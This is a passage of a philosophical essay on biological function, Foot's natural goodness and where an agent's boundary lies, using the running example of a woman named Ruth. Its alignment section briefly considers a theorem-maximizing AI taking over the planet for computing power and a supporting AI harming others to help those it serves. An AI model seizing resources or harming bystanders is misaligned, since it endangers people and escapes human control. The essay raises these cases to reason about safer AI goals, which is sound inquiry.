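The usual objection is that the argument also covers artifacts. A chef's knife is functionally organized too, with a curved blade for rocking back and forth and a sharp edge for fine cuts. Washing it by hand keeps it sharp, but most people wouldn't say that this benefits the knife. Biocentrists often answer that a knife's purposes derive from ours. John Basl, who bases an organism's ends on its history of selection, accepts that artifacts have interests but argues that these interests don't matter morally. In his example, the last woman on Earth does nothing wrong if she destroys her remaining machines. Moosavi points out that she would also do nothing wrong if the machines had no interests.

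She thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, in assuming that whatever has an end must benefit from achieving it. Ruth's eyes are for seeing, but Ruth is the one who benefits when they work. An exercise routine can have the purpose of making her fitter, but nobody thinks her getting fitter is good for the routine. The organizational account has the same problem. It may show that the heart's pumping keeps the heart in existence, but it doesn't follow that the heart benefits from continuing to exist, or even that the body benefits from its own continued existence.

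Moosavi's solution reverses the order of explanation. When we say that something has a function, we already assume that someone or something benefits from it. People benefit from a knife. The roots of a wild tree would still have their function if there were no people or other outsiders to benefit, so the beneficiary must be the tree. This excludes the knife, but it works only if functions presuppose value, which many philosophers of biology deny.

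Moosavi acknowledges that the argument can't establish on its own which things have interests or what those interests are. It might convince someone that Ruth's heart couldn't have a function unless things could go well or badly for her, but they couldn't work out from it whether having children would be good for her.

### Goals that presuppose value

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reaches a similar conclusion about goals. He considers an attempt, inspired by cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), to define goals without mentioning value. On this approach, a goal-directed system is one that tends to return to a certain state after disturbances and can reach it from different starting points. For example, mammals keep their blood at about 90 percent water. If the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they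 release it.

But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any side, and nobody thinks it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent factors govern the system. Bedau replies with increasingly complex pendulums. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, both gravity and temperature govern its motion. If we put a magnet under a steel pendulum, two independent forces bring it back to rest. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal, and Bedau argues that further complications wouldn't give it one either.

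His own explanation is that the marble's movements don't benefit anyone. Suppose an animal keeps its balance using an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl. The object moves exactly as the marble did, but its movement now has a purpose, because the animal benefits from being able to balance.

A defender of the organizational account could object that this example adds both a benefit and an animal that maintains itself, and perhaps the self-maintenance makes the difference. Bedau considers whether the larger system could be responsible, and points out that a complex solar system can contain something like the marble and bowl without having any goals. But a solar system doesn't build and repair its own parts as an animal does.

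His comparison of a plant with the whirlpool in a draining bathtub is a better answer. Both need a steady supply of water. The water is good for the plant, but it only keeps the whirlpool going, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Mossio and colleagues could reply that the whirlpool lacks distinct parts, but it is hard to see why having distinct parts would make it good for something to continue.

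If goals depend on what is good for a thing, then explaining what is good for it by its goals is circular. Bedau thinks this needn't be a serious problem, because we could explain value in some other way, and even if the two ideas depend on each other, learning how they are connected can still be informative. This is a fair defense of a theory about what goals are, but it is less helpful to someone trying to find out Ruth's goals, who has to start by knowing either some of her goals or what is good for her.

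Bedau doesn't explain why plants can be better or worse off and whirlpools can't, which he says would take a theory of value. But he thinks it is fairly uncontroversial that we can find out whether a plant is healthy or flourishing by studying it. A botanist does this by comparing the plant with others of its kind, and perhaps we could judge how Ruth is doing in the same way.

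## Does what is good for a kind of creature settle what its members value?

A forester who knows how oaks live can tell that an oak with shallow roots is a poor one without attributing any desires to it. Aristotle thought we could judge human lives in a similar way, and several philosophers have revived the idea since the 1990s. If the idea is right, we can tell which of Ruth's choices are mistakes by asking what it is for a human to live well.

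### Aristotle's function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that our purposes must end somewhere, then says that nearly everyone calls the final end *eudaimonia*, translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". People disagree about what it consists in. Some say pleasure, others wealth or honor. In Book I, chapter 7, he tries to make progress by looking for the function (*ergon*, literally "work") of a human being. His argument runs roughly as follows.

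1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as with a flute player or a sculptor.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. This function must be peculiar to human beings.
4. People share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with horses and oxen. What remains is a life of activity guided by reason.
5. So the human function is activity of the soul in accordance with reason.
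6. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member but performs it well. A lyre player plays the lyre, and a good lyre player plays it well.
7. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtues, or excellences, that belong to it.
8. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

By "soul" Aristotle means whatever makes a living thing alive, so plants have souls too.

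He supports step 2 mainly by asking whether carpenters and shoemakers could have functions while human beings had none, and by pointing to the eye, the hand and the foot. Neither comparison proves much. Carpenters have a function because people want furniture, and an eye has one because it serves a body, but it doesn't follow that a whole person has a function.

Step 3 is also doubtful, since people are the only animals that cook or commit fraud. Aristotle could answer that fraud is reason used badly, and that the virtues in step 7 exclude it. But then the theory of the virtues provides most of the account of what is good for people, and the function argument shows only that this good involves reason.

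The most serious difficulty is in step 1. Being good *as* a flute player is different from having a life that is good *for* the player, since playing well may ruin her wrists and leave her poor. A defender might reply that people can give up the flute but can't give up being human. This explains why the human standard always applies to Ruth, but not why meeting it would benefit her.

The argument does lead to a sensible conclusion about the chocolate. Aristotle distinguishes a part of us that reasons from a part that can obey reason, and appetite belongs to the second. If Ruth has thought about sugar and decided against it, her craving at nine o'clock is a failure to obey. Her decision about children comes from the part that reasons, so going against what selection favors doesn't by itself make it a failure. In the office version of her story, however, the resolution to give up sugar comes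 from her colleagues, so it is no longer clear whether reason supports the resolution or the craving.

### From oak roots to promises

The best-known modern version is in Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001). It builds on work by her student Michael Thompson (not the Thompson of the sucrose example), who was interested in field-guide sentences such as "bobcats breed in the spring". Millum (2006) explains in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* that such a sentence describes a kind of animal rather than any particular one, and that its present tense doesn't refer to a particular time.

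We also can't translate a statement about a kind, such as "Human beings have 32 teeth", into a claim about all, most or some of its members. The statement is true even though most people don't have the full set. "Some humans have 32 teeth" is true too, but it leaves out that having them is characteristic of humans. Thompson argues that adding "other things being equal" doesn't help, because we need more statements of the same sort to say which other things matter.

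These sentences describe what Thompson calls a life form, the characteristic way of living of a kind of organism. Together with a fact about an individual, they support a judgment about how it is doing:

Oaks have deep roots.

This oak doesn't have deep roots.

So this oak is defective in that respect.

The standard depends on the kind. A worker bee without a sting is defective, while a wolf without a sting is perfectly all right.

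Foot saw that this inference would treat harmless differences as defects. Hearts thump, but a silent heart that pumped well wouldn't be defective. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but a bird without the patch may live just as well. She therefore counts the lack of a feature as a defect only if the feature plays a part in the creature's way of living. An oak's roots do, because they help the tree develop and maintain itself.

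According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Thompson argues that we can't identify something as an organism without relying on its life form, so these claims aren't just things people say about plants. For example, to say that an animal is eating is to say that it is taking in something normally nutritious for its kind. Swallowing some material that just happened to help it live would be a lucky accident. Similarly, a fern's growth can go wrong in a way that the growth of a trash heap can't.

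Foot applies the same pattern to the human will. People depend on one another, so they need some way of getting others to do things for them, and promising is one. A person who breaks promises therefore has a defect, as the shallow-rooted oak does. Keeping promises is good in people even though it may sometimes seriously harm the person who does it, just as swiftness is good in deer even though a swift deer may run into a trap that a slower one would have missed.

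Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), gives a fuller list of ends. She says we evaluate plants by how well their features help the individual survive and the species continue. For social animals she adds a third end, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and a fourth, the good functioning of the group. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt does badly on the fourth, however fit it is. Hursthouse thinks virtues such as honesty and courage serve all four ends in human life. But the ends can conflict, as they do when Ruth damages her back by nursing her father, and the list doesn't rank them.

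Foot and Hursthouse both hold that reason changes what living well involves. In Foot's words, other animals "go for the good (thing) that they see", while people "go for what they see as good". She therefore treats childlessness differently in people and in plants. An inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them needn't be. Moosavi explains in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* that having children is tied to other human goods, such as parents' love and ambition for their children and the special role of grandparents. Other goods can also give someone a reason not to have a family. Foot mentions the demands of work, which is one of Ruth's reasons.

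Foot also discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose execution over service in the Nazi SS. She considers his choice rational even if it served neither his interests nor his strongest desire. She could say the same of Ruth running into a burning house, which is a complete failure on the self-maintenance account. As for the chocolate, Foot points out that we call people foolish when they endanger their future for a trivial, passing desire.

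These verdicts match Ruth's own better than those of any earlier account. But Foot reaches them by considering what counts as a good reason for a person, and it is unclear how much the comparison with oaks contributed.

### Traits that are natural and cruel

Millum thinks the comparison would contribute something quite different if we took it seriously. He accepts that living things have functions but argues that evolutionary biology explains them better than Foot does. Neither Foot nor Thompson gives us much idea of how to find out whether a stag's antlers are for fighting off predators, competing with other males, or both, whereas biologists can test such claims. For example, many male crickets give their mates a parcel of food, which might be an investment in the young or a way to prolong mating. Experiments and a reconstruction of the trait's ancestry suggested that in most crickets it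 serves to prolong mating.

The evolutionary account also makes Thompson's puzzling sentences less puzzling. Millum suggests that "the S is F" means

for every x, if x is an S and conditions N hold for x, then x is F

where N stands for the conditions under which the trait developed and did its work when selection favored it. Someone who loses teeth to a diet of sweets is then no exception to "human beings have 32 teeth", because those conditions no longer hold.

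Foot and Thompson reject this approach because a life form concerns how a creature lives now, while an adaptation concerns the history of its species. Millum replies that we could count something as a function only if it is an adaptation that is still useful. This would connect the creature's history with its present life.

This notion of function runs into trouble when we apply it to virtue. A deer with longer legs and less fat could be faster, but it would have smaller energy stores or take longer to mature. Selection therefore favors a moderate speed. Millum argues that selection would favor moderate honesty for a similar reason.

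We can see why with a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Suppose two farmers each gain 3 in a season when both work and 1 when neither does. If only one works, the shirker gains 5 and the worker gets nothing. After each season there is a probability w that they will farm together again. If your partner works until you shirk and never works with you afterwards, your average total from always working is

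3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

and your average total from always shirking is

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Working brings more than not working if w is above 1/2. With a neighbor you will probably meet again (w = 0.9), working brings 30 and not working brings 14. With a stranger you will probably never see again (w = 0.1), not working is better, at about 5.1 to 3.3. A human who functioned well in the evolutionary sense would therefore keep promises to friends and business partners and break some promises to strangers.

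Millum argues that if moral goodness were good functioning, we could morally criticize people for being kind to strangers or for failing to exploit the vulnerable. He finds this absurd, so he concludes that "good" in "good roots" doesn't mean what it means in "good person".

According to Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, other critics cite research suggesting that natural selection favored infanticide, rape, xenophobia and a taste for dominance in certain circumstances. Scholars dispute some of this research, but Moosavi thinks it would be strange if the case for justice depended on the outcome.

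Defenders of Foot usually reply that she never meant to derive ethics from survival and reproduction. Micah Lott argues that people characteristically pursue their ends by reasoning about them, and that we learn what good reasoning is by acquiring practical wisdom rather than by doing biology. This reply deals with examples like xenophobia, since a wise person can see what is wrong with it even if it helped her ancestors.

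It also creates a new problem. Foot wanted to show that moral goodness is part of nature, and Moosavi puts her argument this way:

1. Norms of natural goodness are natural.
2. Norms of moral goodness are norms of natural goodness in human beings.
3. So norms of moral goodness are natural.

If natural goodness means evolutionary function, the first premise is secure but the second looks false. If what is naturally good in people depends on practical wisdom, the second premise becomes plausible, but the norms are no longer obviously natural. The same choice arises when we try to identify Ruth's values. A biological standard is independent of her opinions, but she has no reason to accept its conclusions. A standard based on practical wisdom gives better answers, but to apply it we must already know what a wise person would choose.

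### A biological notion of flourishing

William FitzPatrick, one of the critics, points to male elephant seals, which injure and sometimes kill one another in fights over females. Selection favored the fighting, though it doesn't seem to be good for the seals. He takes this to show that biological functions have nothing to do with flourishing. One reply is that fighting helps the winners reproduce, and that reproduction is part of a seal's flourishing. But Moosavi thinks the larger mistake is to assume that biologists recognize only evolutionary functions. They also recognize organizational functions, which she argues presuppose a notion of flourishing.

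Her argument depends on malfunction. A heart that beats irregularly is malfunctioning even though it still circulates blood and keeps the body going, so the standard must be how well the organism maintains itself. If maintaining itself well means being able to survive in a wider range of conditions, we need to know which conditions a creature of this kind should be able to survive, because no organism can survive everywhere. A healthy person can't breathe under water, for example, and this isn't a malfunction.

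A greater ability to survive isn't always better, either. People with Laron syndrome don't respond to growth hormone, so they are very short and prone to obesity and other problems. Studies suggest they have a normal life span and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. If survival were the only standard, their unresponsive growth hormone receptors might be an improvement. Doctors treat them as a malfunction because, according to Moosavi, growth and development are also part of human flourishing.

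This is a good reason to think that survival isn't the only standard in medicine, but it less clearly supports Foot's larger claim. One could give an evolutionary explanation of the Laron case, on which the receptor's job is to respond to growth hormone because earlier receptors did so. Even if biologists need some notion of flourishing, they need only a small part of it. Moosavi herself says that a physiologist studying the body needs little grasp of practical reason, and that a full account of human flourishing lies outside biology. So her argument might help us decide whether Ruth's heart is in good order, but we would still need practical wisdom to answer the question about children.

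### Which kind sets the standard?

So far we have compared Ruth with human beings in general, but she is also a mammal and a primate. Millum notes that Thompson's life forms can belong to a genus or a family as well as a species. Mammals bear young, and we cannot tell from that statement alone that it is the wrong standard for Ruth.

The kind can also be narrower than a species. The worker bee with no sting was defective as a worker, though drones of the same species don't have stings. Workers also leave most of the reproduction to the queen, and nobody calls them defective for it. If worker bees can have their own standard, we might wonder whether people who live for work and solitude can too. Foot would say, correctly, that people aren't born into castes. But people do differ a great deal in temperament, and if we keep narrowing the kind to fit Ruth, she ends up as its only member and could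 never fail by its standard.

Biologists also disagree about what a species is. Some define species by which organisms can interbreed, and others by ancestry or ecological role. Judith Crane and Ronald Sandler discuss what this means for Foot's theory in *Species Concepts and Natural Goodness* (2011). Interbreeding and ancestry show which organisms belong together, but not which of their many ways of living is the proper one. Species also change. If a finch species' way of life is changing, a bird with an unusual beak could be a defective member of the old form or an early member of the new one.

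One reply is that biologists can use different concepts for different purposes, and that a life form is just a group of organisms that live in similar ways. This is reasonable, but it makes the boundaries depend partly on which similarities interest us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot's defenders reply more boldly that biologists couldn't study living things at all without first thinking of them as having life forms. Moosavi is unconvinced by arguments from how we ordinarily think. People ordinarily assume that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, but Newton showed that it doesn't.

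An AI system probably has no life form in Thompson's sense. It is true that language models predict text, but a true general statement about a kind of thing doesn't always give us a standard for judging individuals. Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, for instance, and a mosquito without it isn't a bad mosquito. A language model that predicts text badly seems to be failing because its makers and users wanted it to predict well, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife because its makers and users wanted it to cut well.

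A future system that repaired and sustained itself might be a better candidate, but it would still be hard to say what kind it belonged to. The same trained network can run as thousands of copies with different instructions, and its makers can replace it with a new version that behaves very differently. The people who build an AI system also decide much of what its kind is, whereas oaks were a kind before anyone had a view about what they should be like.

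### Living well and caring about something

Even if we could answer all these objections and had a complete account of human flourishing, we might still not know what Ruth cares about.

Ruth and a sister who wanted four children would belong to the same kind, just as they would share the same emotional systems. Foot would allow that both are choosing well, so we can't use her account to work out which woman made which choice. The kind limits what counts as a good life, but many different lives fall within those limits.

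For many people, the account would probably identify their values in outline, even if it missed the details. Most of us care about health, friends and useful work, so a list of human goods is a sensible first guess about what a stranger values, and a much better one than assuming that she values everything she buys. But it is still a guess, and we would need evidence about Ruth herself to confirm or refute it in her case.

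What is good for people differs most clearly from what they value when they care about the wrong things. Foot thought that a life spent chasing wealth or fame while neglecting good relationships is wasted. Suppose a man chases fame in this way, thinks about it carefully and has no regrets. Foot may be right that he is wasting his life, but it would be odd to add that he has secretly valued his relationships all along. His mistake is about what is worth valuing, and we can recognize it only because we already know that he values fame.

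Foot would accept this, since she was writing about what makes people good and didn't claim to identify what they value. Her theory isn't mainly about welfare either. The farm boy acted well as a human being and died as a result. Living up to the standard of one's kind, faring well, and caring about something are therefore three different things, and Ruth could do any one of them without the others.

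An Aristotelian might try to connect human flourishing to what Ruth values by appealing to reason. If people characteristically act on what they see as good, then what Ruth sees as good when she reasons well belongs to her flourishing. This gives real weight to her decision about children. But the content of her good now comes from Ruth, and the human life form supplies only a standard for reasoning. The appeal to reason also raises John McDowell's question about a wolf that acquires reason and can ask why it should go on hunting with the pack.

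### Flourishing in AI alignment

Some writers on AI think it should be guided by a standard that doesn't depend on what people care about. They draw on natural law, a tradition going back to Thomas Aquinas, which holds that we can discover what is good for human beings by studying what human beings are. On this view, preferences can't guide an AI, for much the same reasons that they were a poor guide to Ruth's values.

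Natural-law writers also object that other approaches to alignment, whether they tell an AI to pursue good outcomes or to follow rules, get their authority from whoever chose the outcomes or rules. Anyone who gains control of the system can choose different ones. On their view, a standard found in human nature would not change with whoever controls the system. An AI would learn from subjects such as biology, psychology and history what is good for people, including health, social bonds, meaningful work and the ability to direct one's own life.

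Gabriel had considered something similar and objected that what is in a person's interest may still be wrong. Stealing may benefit a thief, for example. The natural-law reply is that stealing isn't in the thief's interest, because the act itself goes against his well-being. This may be true, but nobody could learn it from biology or psychology alone, because it depends on a moral view about what well-being includes, as Lott's reply to the nasty examples did.

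A favorite illustration is a child who tries to draw a triangle but gives it four sides. The drawing is supposed to be wrong because of what a triangle is, regardless of what anybody prefers. But the same drawing would be a perfectly good quadrilateral, and it counts as a bad triangle only because the child was trying to draw one, so the example seems to rely on the child's purpose.

Natural-law writers also appeal to organs such as the heart, which can fail to do its job whether or not anyone cares. Critics answer that organs have many functions. Leg muscles help circulate blood, and bones make blood cells and store calcium as well as supporting the body. Eating is also a way of being with other people. Defenders reply that a thing with many functions still has functions, and that natural law leaves room for variation in temperament and ways of thinking.

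A creature with many functions still has functions, but having many makes it harder to reach a single verdict about what is good for it. If Ruth shares her chocolate with a lonely neighbor, it is bad for her blood sugar and good for her friendships, and we need some way to weigh the two. An AI that weighed them for her would also have to respect her ability to direct her own life, which is on the list of goods, so it would have to find out what she wants.

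Outside the natural law tradition, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also connects alignment with human flourishing. An AI that had this idea would presumably treat flourishing as a target and try to produce as much of it as possible.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that this answer misunderstands what flourishing is. Friends who talk openly are being good friends in a way that deepens the friendship, rather than producing a separate thing called friendship or going through a ritual for its own sake. The essay sums up this structure as "promote x x-ingly", so that caring about kindness means promoting kindness kindly.

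Its main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, often of a different sort. For instance, an elegant proof may suggest a new definition, which may lead to a stronger theorem. The essay generalizes this into the idea of a practice, a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions. In a flourishing practice, actions that do well by the standards reliably help bring about others that do.

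This changes how we would look for someone's values. If we count only intrinsic values, we may take Ruth's solitude to be just a means because it helps her work. On the essay's view, mutual support among the things she cares about is a good sign that she values them. Her solitude helps her work and her work gives her solitude a point, so it is reasonable to think she values both.

The organizational account also relied on the way parts of Ruth's life keep one another going, but it had to include her chocolate habit. A practice must also have a standard of doing well that the activity itself helps to develop. Years of gardening teach Ruth to see what a good garden is. Eating the same chocolate every evening doesn't teach her much, though a connoisseur might argue that it can teach her to judge chocolate.

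For AI, the essay suggests that a system devoted to mathematics as a practice would be less dangerous than one that maximized the number of theorems, because taking over the planet for computing power might yield theorems but wouldn't be excellent mathematics. The essay acknowledges that someone still has to obtain computers, and it proposes separate supporting practices for such jobs, similar to the work of a couples' therapist, who helps a relationship without being part of it. It also acknowledges that a supporting AI might harm other people to help the ones it serves.

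The structure also fits some things nobody would call flourishing. In a feud, each family avenges its dead, and a well-executed revenge reliably provokes another. Over the years the families develop exacting standards for what honor requires. This looks a lot like promoting vengeance vengefully. A defender of the essay could answer that feuds destroy the people they depend on, but some feuds have lasted for generations. We seem to need a further judgment that mathematics is worth doing and vengeance isn't.

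Practices have one advantage over life forms, because an AI system could take part in a practice without being alive. Practices also belong to more than one person. Ruth learned to garden from her father, uses seeds that other people bred, and judges her roses by standards that existed before she was born. If her values lie partly in practices like this one, it is not obvious that they are all inside her.

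## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

Before we can say whether Ruth's values are all inside her, we need to know what counts as Ruth. This is particularly difficult for functional accounts. A heart has the function of pumping because its pumping does something for a larger system, the body. But if we ask why the heart is part of the body and a splinter in the thumb isn't, the obvious answer is that only the heart has a function there. That answer is circular, because we had to know what counts as the body to identify the heart's function.

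Treating skin as the boundary doesn't avoid this circularity. A swallowed coin is inside Ruth's skin but isn't part of her, and most of her hair is part of her but outside her skin. If we say that skin is the boundary because it keeps the rest of her in, we are again explaining the boundary by a function. To avoid the circularity, an account has to identify the system by something other than what its parts are for.

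### Genes, organisms and groups

A history of selection might show where an agent ends and its environment begins. Hearts spread because pumping helped whole animals survive and reproduce, which suggests that the heart serves the whole animal. Many environmental philosophers use this reasoning to argue that a maple tree has ends of its own and a forest doesn't. Basl argues in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* that selection can't support that distinction.

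Accounts based on function and flourishing need ends that are a matter of objective fact and that don't really belong to some other being. Basl gives cases that meet only one of these conditions. It may be an objective fact that a host has the end of feeding its parasite, but that end is really the parasite's. If a child decides that a stone has ends, they would be the stone's own, but they would be arbitrary.

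Having parts with functions isn't enough to give a whole ends, because the endocrine system has such parts but no ends of its own. These philosophers must therefore claim that selection acts only on organisms. Basl tests this claim against the main views about the level at which selection acts, using the example of animals that pair for life, some of which share their food.

To put numbers on the example, suppose an animal has 4 offspring if neither it nor its partner shares. Sharing costs the sharer 1 offspring and gives its partner 3 more. Two sharers then have 6 each, and in a mixed pair the sharer has 3 and its partner has 7. Suppose also that half the animals are sharers, and that three quarters of each type pair with their own type. The averages are

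sharers: ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 3 = 5.25

non-sharers: ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 7 = 4.75

so sharing spreads.

Multi-level realists, such as Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, think selection really works at several levels. Pairs of sharers have 12 offspring between them, against 10 for mixed pairs and 8 for pairs in which neither animal shares, so selection between pairs favors sharing. Within a mixed pair, selection favors the animal that doesn't share. If selection acts on pairs, a pair can have ends, just as an animal can.

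Conventionalists think there is no fact about the level at which selection acts. We can describe the same numbers as selection between pairs or as individual sharers having more offspring on average, whichever is more convenient. We could therefore talk only about organisms, but they would then have ends only because of how somebody chose to model them.

Reductionists hold that selection really works at just one level. If that level is the gene, as in Richard Dawkins's early work, then bodies are vehicles that carry genes, and groups can be vehicles too. If that level is the organism, we need a reason to exclude groups. The biologist George Williams appealed to simplicity, arguing that we should not assume selection at a higher level when selection at a lower level will explain a trait. Basl replies that selection between groups requires only groups with heritable differences that affect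 their success. If such groups exist, it isn't extravagant to assume selection between them, and if they don't, we can reject it without appealing to simplicity.

This is a convincing case against giving ends to organisms alone, but it doesn't show that organisms have none. On multi-level realism, Ruth, her genes and some of the groups she belongs to could all have ends. These ends may conflict, and we can't tell from the history of selection which of them we mean when we ask what Ruth values. Tools are also selected, because people copy the ones that work. Basl notes that if this cultural selection counts, it becomes harder to give ends to trees and deny them to corkscrews.

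Even if we settle on the organism, selected effects extend beyond its body. Suppose a gene makes beavers build tighter dams. The dam holds back a lake, the lake keeps predators away from the lodge, and more young survive. We could remove the advantage by blunting the beaver's teeth or by making the dam leak. If a beaver includes everything that selection shaped in this way, it includes the dam and perhaps the lake.

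Dawkins, who set out the idea of the extended phenotype in a 1982 book of that name, still distinguished a beaver from its dam. He thought organisms are distinctive because nearly all the genes in one body can reach the next generation only through the same eggs or sperm, so what helps one of them usually helps the rest. This criterion escapes the circle because it picks out an animal without saying what its parts are for. But it depends on which genes reproduce together, and reproduction has already proved a poor guide to what Ruth values.

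### Gut bacteria, a tumor and an insulin pump

The organizational account, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that maintains it, draws the boundary around a loop. Montévil and Mossio describe the loop more exactly in terms of constraints. A constraint affects how a process runs, and the process doesn't use it up, at least for as long as the process takes. An artery directs the flow of blood and is still the same artery after a heartbeat, although over the years it wears and cells have to repair it. A set of constraints is closed if, for every constraint C in the set,

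(1) C depends on at least one other constraint in the set, and

(2) at least one other constraint in the set depends on C.

This explains how an organism can be open and closed at once. Food and oxygen pass through Ruth and change on the way, while the constraints that direct them maintain one another. It also puts some things clearly outside her, such as the sun, which she depends on but which doesn't depend on her.

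The bacteria in her gut seem to be inside the loop. They break down fiber she can't digest, the cells lining her gut live partly on the products, and the gut gives the bacteria food and shelter. A tumor seems to be outside the loop, even if it grew from her own cells, because it depends on her organs but they don't depend on it.

Both answers are reasonable but less secure than they look. Tumors release signals that make new blood vessels grow toward them, so a tumor and its new vessels depend on each other. If we add the tumor and these vessels to Ruth's set, every member still meets both conditions. We could even combine Ruth with an unrelated oak and get a closed set, because the constraints in each are already closed.

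The obvious fix is to require that the set not divide into two sets that are each closed. This excludes the oak and the tumor, but also the gut bacteria, because each bacterium has its own loop and Ruth's organs would still form a loop without it. Her cells also contain loops, so if we look closely enough, the requirement may divide Ruth too.

Now suppose Ruth develops diabetes and wears an insulin pump. She depends on the pump to control how fast insulin enters her blood, and it depends on her to charge and refill it. It has no loop of its own, so the repair doesn't exclude it. The pump therefore counts as part of Ruth, while the bacteria do not. Her refrigerator may count too, since it preserves her food and she keeps it running. Supporters of self-maintenance accounts don't insist that an agent be a single organism anyway, and Basl notes that they readily allow collectives to have ends.

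Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed criteria for agents in 2009. As *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) summarizes them, a system must define its own individuality, be the source of activity in its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. A gut bacterium that swims toward food plausibly meets all three. Some insulin pumps measure blood sugar and adjust the dose, but engineers set their boundaries and doctors choose their targets. A tumor's cells grow without an outside push, but they compete with one another, so it is doubtful that the tumor as a whole regulates itself by any norm.

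These criteria separate agents from other things better than closure does. They imply that Ruth has a vast number of agents in her gut and wears a device that isn't one. But we still don't know whether any of these things are parts of her. The individuality criterion ought to settle this, but we would probably need something like closure again to explain how a system defines its own individuality.

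### A boundary made of probabilities

Another approach draws the boundary by asking which facts help us predict which others. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in this sense. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Once we know the state of the Markov blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a cell membrane, which mediates everything that passes between a cell and its surroundings.

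The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain the idea with a house alarm that either a burglar or a cat can set off. A neighbor, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but because of his tinnitus he sometimes phones when it is silent. If we know whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is, knowing about the burglar or the cat doesn't help us predict his call. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the call's Markov blanket, though nobody would think of them as its physical edge.

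To see what happens when we use blankets to find an agent, we can follow Ruth as she waters her roses:

flower bed → eyes → decision → arm → watering can → flower bed tomorrow

Each step depends directly on the one before it, and tomorrow's bed also depends on today's. We can assume for now that Ruth has no memory, so her decision depends only on what she sees.

Suppose the bed is dry. When her arm tips the can, water comes out 80 percent of the time, because the can is sometimes empty. If water comes out, the bed will be moist tomorrow with probability 0.95, and if none comes out, with probability 0.1. Once we know that her arm tipped the can, the probability of a moist bed is

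0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

and knowing what she decided doesn't change it. Her eyes and arm therefore form a blanket with her decision inside and the can outside.

But once we know that water came out, the probability is 0.95, and neither her decision nor the movement of her arm changes it. So her eyes and the can also form a blanket, with her decision and her arm inside, which makes the can part of the agent's surface, just as her eyes are. Both blankets meet the definition exactly. We could also draw a blanket around the can alone, made up of her arm and the flower bed on both days.

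Memory makes the boundary harder to draw. If Ruth remembers watering yesterday, her memory carries information about the soil that today's glance may not. Conditioning on the state of her eyes and arm today then no longer makes her decision independent of the bed, so we need the whole history of what she saw and did. This again gives us two possible blankets, one that includes the history of her arm and one that includes the history of the can, and the independence condition still doesn't favor either.

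Even an agent's memory may lie partly outside it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which the environment served as external memory for reinforcement learning agents. It also proves that in some environments an agent needs fewer observations to represent its history. If Ruth sticks a dated label in the soil whenever she waters, part of her record of watering is in the flower bed.

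Karl Friston and others nonetheless use Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. This is part of the free energy principle, according to which living things persist by minimizing a quantity that roughly measures how badly they predict what they sense. In a simulation Friston published in 2013, particles drift through a fluid and affect one another over short distances. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and identified their blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the eight much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

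Bruineberg and colleagues find this less surprising than it looks. When forces act only over short distances, the particles that affect a cluster tend to be the ones around it. The analysis also ignored some of the forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different network. Above all, Friston had to say what was inside before he could find the blanket, and we would have to do the same for Ruth.

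Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. They compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to rivers. Contour lines are useful but aren't physical features of the land, and the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't show that any Friston blankets exist.

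Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are the same mathematical object in different settings. The number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers as among the real numbers, though only the real numbers include others between 1 and 2. He also denies that anyone has to believe in the boundaries, because they are scientific models that scientists can compare by how well they fit the evidence. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, also reject a sharp distinction and suggest a continuum between useful models and real boundaries.

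Ramstead's reply defends the science well, but it gives up what we wanted from a boundary. If the edge of an agent is a useful fiction, the can is part of Ruth when it is useful to say so. Some researchers welcome this flexibility. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that a blanket need not follow the body's surface and that technology can move it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lets boundaries move, partly in answer to the criticism that blankets don't suit things that exchange matter with their surroundings. This could help with a growing plant, but we would still need a reason to follow one blanket rather than another.

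### Would it act differently?

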